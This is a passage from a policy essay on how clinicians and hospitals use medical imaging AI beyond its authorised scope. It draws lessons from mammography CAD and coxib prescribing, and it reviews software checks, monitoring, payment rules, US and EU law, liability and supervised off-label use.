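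A randomised trial in England had a better result. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Two readers generally find more cancers than one, so CAD apparently helped in the trial. American clinics added CAD to a single reader instead of using it to replace a second one, and they had no trial protocol to follow. Like coxibs, CAD provided less benefit in ordinary use than in a trial.

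In several respects, CAD is a closer match to current AI than COX-2 drugs are. The clinic generally decided whether to install it. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used it and 82 never did, and some of the rest worked at one site that had it and another that did not. Nobody at the clinic could easily see that CAD wasn't helping, and it had become routine before large studies settled whether it did.

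CAD also offers some evidence of a kind of out-of-scope use that no coxib study could have shown. It was meant to point out possible cancers, not to clear the rest of the breast. But Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. The unmarked lesions may have been fainter ones that radiologists would have dismissed anyway. The eye-tracking study largely avoids that problem because the same readers saw the same mammograms with and without AI. Both studies suggest that specialists can treat a missing mark as an all-clear, which is the mistake the FDA warned about with stroke software.

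Radiologists mostly used CAD on the women it was meant for, so its history doesn't show whether clinicians will run a tool on untested patients or scanners. It also doesn't show whether specialists or generalists would be more careless, because generalists didn't use CAD.

Its disappointing accuracy also does not predict that modern AI will fail at its intended task. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cancers appearing between screening rounds did not increase. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in Denmark and Germany, without more false alarms.

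CAD is therefore a better guide than coxibs to how hospitals will adopt AI and how radiologists may respond when the AI marks nothing on an image. Coxibs are the better comparison when an individual doctor decides for each patient whether to use a product. A GP using a chatbot or a skin-lesion tool fits that description more closely than a radiologist whose software runs automatically.

### Whether coxibs were typical

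Coxibs would be a misleading precedent if doctors had overused them far more than other drugs. There is no general rate of overuse to compare them with, but there are estimates of off-label use. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of American office prescriptions were off-label, and their figures imply that about 15% of the total were both off-label and poorly supported by evidence. Off-label use can be more common soon after a drug's launch. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research in which it made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of approval.

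These figures show that doctors often prescribe outside a drug's label, whereas coxib overuse mostly stayed within it. The American study that found off-label use more common with older drugs is more relevant to AI. It covered all kinds of drugs and classed 25% of prescription uses as off-label and 54% as contraindicated, meaning that the patient had a characteristic that counts against taking the drug. Only a third of uses were for a recognised purpose in a patient with no contraindication. A rate this high probably includes many minor warnings that doctors had good reason to override, but it still suggests that a printed limit often does not stop a prescription.

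Other drugs have also spread beyond the patients for whom they offer good value. *Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure* calls this "leakage" and cites an Australian study of proton pump inhibitors in which 49.8% of the cases examined did not meet the government's criteria for subsidised use. The figure for Ontario's restricted drugs, nearly always coxibs, was 66%. The two sets of rules differed, but coxibs look like a fairly bad case of a common problem. The paper also mentions Herceptin, which doctors were giving to women with early breast cancer before it was licensed for that use. Regulators later approved that use, so leakage sometimes occurs because doctors adopt a treatment before the rules allow it.

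The speed of uptake was more unusual, at least in the United States. In the Dutch records, rofecoxib accounted for about 5% of patients starting an NSAID in its first six months, the lowest share of the five new drugs. Coxibs already accounted for 35% of American visits involving an NSAID prescription in 1999. The American figure covers two drugs and includes repeat prescriptions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The health system seems to have affected uptake as much as the drug did.

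Specialists do not always prescribe off-label more than other physicians. *Off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs by non-psychiatrist physicians in three general hospitals* found that 45.1% of German patients prescribed psychiatric drugs by non-psychiatrists received at least one off-label. Earlier studies had reported lower rates for psychiatric wards, though the comparison is rough because the patients and years differed. In other fields, specialists often prescribe off-label. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* gives estimates of 50% to 75% for cancer therapies and reports that 62% of children's outpatient visits in one large study led to an off-label prescription. Few AI tools are labelled for children, so paediatric specialists may well use them off-label too.

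Specialists also give better care in some respects. *Specialty Care Use in US Patients with Chronic Diseases* cites a review in which they were better equipped than generalists to treat heart attacks, depression and HIV, but more likely to overuse diagnostic procedures. The mix of patients each group sees also affects such comparisons. If the pattern holds for AI, specialists will run diagnostic tools more often than they need to, including on patients with little to gain, but will notice sooner than generalists when a result makes no sense.

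## What could limit the use of AI tools beyond their scope

Payment restrictions limited coxib use far more than advice did, but payers could intervene only when a doctor wrote a prescription. AI use can be limited at more points. Developers can program a tool to refuse unsuitable scans, hospitals can decide whose scans reach it, insurers can withhold payment for some uses, and legislators can set penalties for companies or users. It is hardest to prevent a doctor from reading too much into a result, because by then the software has worked as intended.

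### Checks inside the software

Along with the image, a scan file normally records the patient's age, the body part, the make of scanner and settings such as slice thickness. A developer can program the tool to check these entries and reject any scan that doesn't match the conditions it was tested under. Such a check would keep an adult chest X-ray tool from running on a three-year-old, and it would have rejected scans from the unfamiliar portable X-ray machine in the invented example. It makes few mistakes when the entries are complete and correct. But the developer has to know the tool's limits to program them, and many companies have not even stated which patients their product is for.

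Some problems don't appear in the entries, such as a patient moving during the scan or having anatomy unlike any in the training images. The software can measure how much a scan differs from the training images and reject the most unusual ones, but it will sometimes reject good scans too. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans are unsuitable, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. It stops 180 unsuitable scans, lets 20 through and rejects 490 good ones. Nearly three-quarters of its rejections are wrong, so staff would soon want to switch it off. A more lenient check would wrongly reject fewer scans but let more unsuitable ones through.

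Those error rates are invented. The stroke software at the two hospitals returned no result for up to 11% of scans, but that figure does not show how many of the scans were unsuitable. A missing result can also mislead users, and it may have misled the less experienced ones in the experiment on withheld predictions.

Hospitals can also watch for changes over time. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, describe a method that works without knowing which patients were ill. Staff compare the tool's recent inputs and outputs with those from when the hospital first installed it. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the original share of results in each category, *Q* is the current share and *M* is the average of the two, then:

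Divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The score is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new results have nothing in common. In the British mammography programme where a software upgrade roughly tripled the recall rate, a rise from 13% to 39% would give a score of 0.066. A rise from 13% to 18%, about the most that chance would usually produce in a week of 200 scans, would give 0.003. The hospital could set an alarm between these two scores.

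In an example from Venugopal and colleagues, a scanner received a software update in week 6 and the divergence passed the alarm level in week 7. Staff paused the triage tool while they corrected how it prepared the images, then retested it and put it back into use. By week 10 the score was back to normal.

This method is better at detecting a sudden change in a machine than a small, steady number of unsuitable patients. If a tool flags 10% of adults and 30% of children, and children make up 5% of its patients, it will flag 11% of patients overall instead of 10%. Few hospitals would notice the difference. If the hospital used the tool on children from the start, their results would be part of the baseline and the method would detect no change.

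None of these checks would have stopped the junior doctor who sent a patient home because triage software had not flagged a brain scan, since both the patient and the scan were the kind the software was meant for. The developer could list the conditions the software does not check for beside every result, but warnings did not fully protect clinicians from wrong advice in the experiments on chest X-rays. Hiding unflagged results until the radiologist has reported might work better, but a doctor who knows the software checks every scan within minutes can still draw a conclusion when no alert appears.

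If one tool rejects a case, a clinician can also turn to another. For example, if an authorised skin-lesion tool rejects a photograph of a child's mole, a GP can upload the photograph to a chatbot.

### Testing, approval and records in hospitals

Hospitals can find some of a tool's limits before patients are affected. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement by radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It advises hospitals to test a tool's accuracy on their own patients before using it, keep monitoring it for changes, and teach users its limits. It also describes signs of weak evidence buyers can look for, such as a single accuracy figure with no range and no account of when the tool fails.

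Hospitals can measure a tool's false-alarm rate locally more easily than its rate of missed cases. If the tool's true specificity is about 90%, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients without the disease to measure it to within 5 percentage points. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to the same precision takes about 140 patients *with* the disease. A stroke centre where one scan in ten shows a blockage would need about 1,400 scans. A breast-screening service that finds five cancers per 1,000 women would need about 28,000 mammograms, and more if it wanted separate results for each type of machine. Most hospitals could collect that many only by using old records or pooling their data.

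Registries can pool the data. The American College of Radiology runs one for imaging AI, and since 2024 it has also run a programme that recognises departments for governing their AI tools systematically. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on AI governance, monitoring and the confidential reporting of safety problems.

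Many hospitals would find this guidance hard to follow, since only about a third of those with FDA-cleared tools in Pew's survey had training and validation details for all of them. An approval committee would have more influence if it approved specific uses instead of whole products. It could approve a chest X-ray tool only for scans of adults taken on two named types of machine, and have IT staff send only those scans to the software. The hospital could then check the logs for other scans getting through. The logs would be less useful for detecting the brain-scan error unless the hospital also recorded when the doctor saw the result and when the patient went home.

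There is little direct evidence that such committees reduce out-of-scope use. The best argument for them comes from cases where nobody had checked the tool beforehand. A test on old records could have exposed the sepsis program's failings before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In the London mammography trial, by contrast, checking first revealed the high recall rates before they could affect anyone's care.

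Constant checking takes staff time. For high-stakes imaging, Venugopal and colleagues favour "human-on-the-loop" oversight, which falls between having people verify every result and letting software run unsupervised. This may be a sensible way to detect a faulty scanner or a failing tool, but it is less suitable for detecting one doctor's misuse, which would barely affect the overall figures.

Committees also have little control over software they did not buy, such as a chatbot on a doctor's own phone, or over updates that add functions to an approved product. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a British workshop on how a product's functions, its links to other systems and its real-world use can change its scope. Participants also tested controls on off-label use and declining performance. AI scribes are obvious candidates for such controls because some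 already go beyond note-taking into clinical reasoning.

### Payment tied to the patient and the reason for the scan

An insurer could pay for an AI tool only when the patient's age, the type of scan and the reason for it match the tool's label. Most of this information is already in the scan file or the doctor's request, so the insurer could check it automatically. That would be closer to British Columbia's case-by-case approval of coxibs than to Ontario's system, in which the doctor only had to state that the patient qualified.

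The history of coxibs and mammography CAD gives good reason to think payment would affect AI use too, provided the insurer pays for the software separately. If the insurer pays a single fee for the scan, there is no separate software payment for it to refuse.

Paying only for uses within the label could also tempt hospitals to misreport. Suppose an insurer pays $20 for each such use, and 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 uses fall outside the label. Accurate records would cost the hospital $20,000. It could hardly change a patient's age, but a clerk could easily write "suspected stroke" as the reason for a scan. The payment rule could therefore make the records that researchers need to measure out-of-scope use unreliable.

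Payment is a poor way to control what doctors do with an AI tool's result, because the insurance claim would look the same whether the doctor used stroke software to speed up a radiologist's reading or treated an unflagged scan as an all-clear.

### American law

The FDA can regulate how companies promote off-label use but not doctors' decisions to use a product that way, and its power over promotion is weaker when the label is vague. If a label does not mention age, for example, use in children may already be on-label, so the company has less need to promote off-label use. Requiring precise labels would strengthen the FDA's existing powers without giving it new authority over medical practice.

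The FDA's authority also depends on whether a product is legally a device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that gives recommendations to clinicians, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that reads scans is still a device, but a program that suggests diagnoses from a typed history may be exempt, and then it has no authorised scope for a doctor to exceed. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

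*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* criticises the FDA for relying on non-binding guidance for AI and for not considering off-label use "in any capacity". The second criticism is slightly overstated, because the FDA sent doctors a letter in 2022 warning them about misusing stroke software, though the letter was only advisory. The law review note proposes binding FDA rules, cooperation with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and further regulation by states and private bodies.

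Binding rules could require companies to build in age checks or report known misuse. A federal rule limiting which patients doctors may use a tool on would be much harder to reconcile with the statute that protects medical practice. States license doctors and have more freedom to act, but their medical boards mostly deal with individual cases after something has gone wrong. A board would be unlikely to notice a hospital-wide setting that sent every child's scan to a tool meant for adults.

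### European law

The European Union has chosen to regulate users as well as manufacturers. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* says that European device law places no regulatory duties on a device's operator. The AI Act adds duties for the "deployer", the person or organisation with authority over the system's use. *Guiding AI in radiology*, from the European Society of Radiology, counts any radiologist or imaging department using AI clinically as a deployer. Hogan Lovells' emphasis on authority suggests that the duties will usually fall on the hospital, though a GP who runs her own practice would have them herself.

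The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, these include AI-enabled medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which covers most diagnostic AI.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers of a high-risk system to take suitable measures to ensure that they use it according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to competent, trained people and monitor how the system works. Where they control the input data, they must make sure the data suit the system's intended purpose. They must also keep its automatic logs for a period that fits that purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, since a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more.

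The duty to follow instructions is stricter than the American rule, but it can only be as precise as the instructions. A hospital that runs a tool on children breaks no clear rule if the manufacturer never specified an age, although it may still have failed to check that the scans were suitable.

A user can also take on the much heavier duties of the provider, the AI Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out when this happens. If a system is not already high-risk, the user becomes the provider by changing its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This applies to general-purpose systems too. If a system is already high-risk, the user becomes the provider by making a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider had not planned for in its original assessment and that affects the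 system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the purpose and risk category of general-purpose systems can be harder to determine.

Courts have yet to settle how these tests apply to medicine, but the following readings seem likely.

| What the user does | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Runs an adult-only tool on a child without changing it | Breaks the duty to follow instructions |
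| Treats a missing flag as an all-clear, against the instructions | Breaks the same duty but does not become the provider |
| Changes an adult tool's cut-off for children without the manufacturer having planned for it | May become the provider |
| Sets up a general chatbot as the hospital's diagnostic service | May become the provider |
| Asks a general chatbot about one patient | Unclear |

The third row shows a drawback. In the German study of children's chest X-rays, a higher cut-off greatly reduced false alarms. A hospital that made this correction could face more legal duties than one that kept the adult setting. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* points out that European device law adds conditions when a health institution modifies software for in-house use. Manufacturers could avoid the problem by including adjustable cut-offs in their original assessment.

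When a user becomes the provider, the original company must share technical documents and disclose known weaknesses, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore put such a statement in its terms and leave the hospital to assess the chatbot without the company's help.

None of the Act's high-risk duties applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, deployers' duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties to these dates. Most of the technical standards that companies need are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated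 in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared.

The 2026 regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must support "AI literacy" but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 25 but not those in Article 26, where device law already gives equal protection.

Most of the AI Act could still stop applying to medical devices before 2028. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would apply the Act to them only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. In late September 2026, the TÜV-Verband was still warning against such a change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), though it represents German testing and inspection companies, which have a commercial interest in more testing. If the proposal removed Article 26 for medical devices, European hospitals would lose the clearest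 legal reason to use their tools according to the instructions.

### Liability when a patient is harmed

The threat of a lawsuit may discourage some out-of-scope use. American courts generally judge malpractice by whether the doctor met the accepted standard of care. Off-label use is not negligent in itself, but if a doctor used stroke software to rule out a stroke, a label warning against that use would be damaging evidence. But if most hospitals used adult tools on teenagers, a doctor who did the same could argue that this was normal practice.

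Fear of liability may discourage good uses of AI along with bad ones. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2024 Italian analysis, argues that current law protects doctors who follow the standard of care, which gives them a reason to reject AI advice even when it would help the patient. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* adds that no professional standard for using AI has developed yet. Doctors may choose their methods, including new ones, but they must tell the patient in detail about the risks of an untested method. By that reasoning, a radiologist who wanted to use a tool meant for adults on a child would need to explain the risks to the parents.

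Europe has made it easier for patients to claim against companies. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* explains that a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and that member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Patients do not have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes proof too difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, though the company can rebut this. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so claims against a careless doctor still depend on national law.

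The directive takes account of how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. A manufacturer that knows hospitals use its adult tool on children may therefore not be able to rely on its label alone. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer.

Liability can work only if someone connects the injury to the software. If doctors miss a patient's stroke, the patient may never learn that a program checked the scan. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to inform people about some high-risk systems, but only those listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic tools are high-risk because they are medical devices under Annex I, so this duty does not cover them.

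### The case against tight limits

Children would lose most from a strict ban on out-of-scope use, because few tools are labelled for them. A ban would protect them from some bad tools. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* (Chng, Tern and colleagues, 2025) cites software for finding fractured vertebrae in adults that detected only 36% of mild fractures in children. The paper also notes that many hospitals treat both adults and children, so staff could use an adult tool on a child without realising it. But a ban based on the label would also block the adult chest X-ray tool tested in Germany, which worked nearly as well in children aged 7 to 14 as in adults.

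Even a tool with poor sensitivity can help if the doctor uses it only as a second look. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 70% of mild fractures, and the software would find 36% of the ones she misses. If she reads the scan first and then considers any extra marks, she could find up to 81%. The benefit disappears if she reads less carefully because she knows the software will check her work, or if false marks take up too much of her time. If she looked only at scans the software had flagged, she would never see nearly two-thirds of the fractures.

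Strict limits might also encourage companies to test their tools on children. That could work for common conditions, but the market for rare diseases may be too small to repay the cost. Chng and colleagues describe software trained on children's heart ultrasounds that was significantly better than an adult program at measuring how well the heart pumped. Such purpose-built tools are clearly preferable where they exist, but a ban would not create them.

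Another objection, that doctors and researchers learn from off-label use, is weaker for AI than for drugs. Researchers have to give a drug to children to learn how it affects them, but they can run software on old scans, or on new ones without telling the treating doctor the result. The German chest X-ray study and the London mammography trial produced useful evidence this way. Such tests can't show how doctors will respond to the results, so some supervised clinical use would still be necessary.

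### Supervised off-label use

Whitney et al. compare three models of ethical responsibility for off-label imaging AI. They favour a shared model, in which each party, including patients or their representatives, agrees in advance on what it will do to make the use safe. This is more practical than assigning blame after harm occurs, but shared responsibility can leave everyone assuming that somebody else has checked. A hospital would therefore need to name the person who can stop the off-label use.

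An example from fertility medicine suggests which uses to allow. Chng and colleagues describe an Australian clinic that introduced a new genetic test for embryos too early. The test did not use AI, but its results in practice differed greatly from those in the validation studies, and the clinic appears to have discarded embryos that the test had wrongly labelled abnormal. Experts have argued that unproven technology may help to decide which embryo to transfer first, but not which to discard. By the same principle, doctors could use an untested tool to prioritise scans for reading, but not to decide which patients to send home.

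A hospital that wanted to use an adult fracture tool on children could first test it on old scans and adjust the cut-off, if the manufacturer allowed this. It could then run the tool in the background on new patients. If it remained accurate, radiologists could see the results after making their own reading, with the parents' consent and a record of every case.

The hospital would need to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough. If the tool found all of the first 30 fractures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a miss rate above 3% would take about 100 fractures with no misses. Several children's hospitals would probably have to share cases, and they would need to report results by age, since average accuracy could be high even if the tool failed in toddlers.

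The manufacturer could use these records to support a wider label. The 2026 changes to the AI Act allow companies to test high-risk medical AI under a testing plan in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. This may offer a route for new versions meant for children. But a company might accept the extra use and never pay for the studies needed to authorise it. A supervised programme could therefore become a permanent way around the label unless it had an end date, after which the hospital would have to stop or justify continuing.
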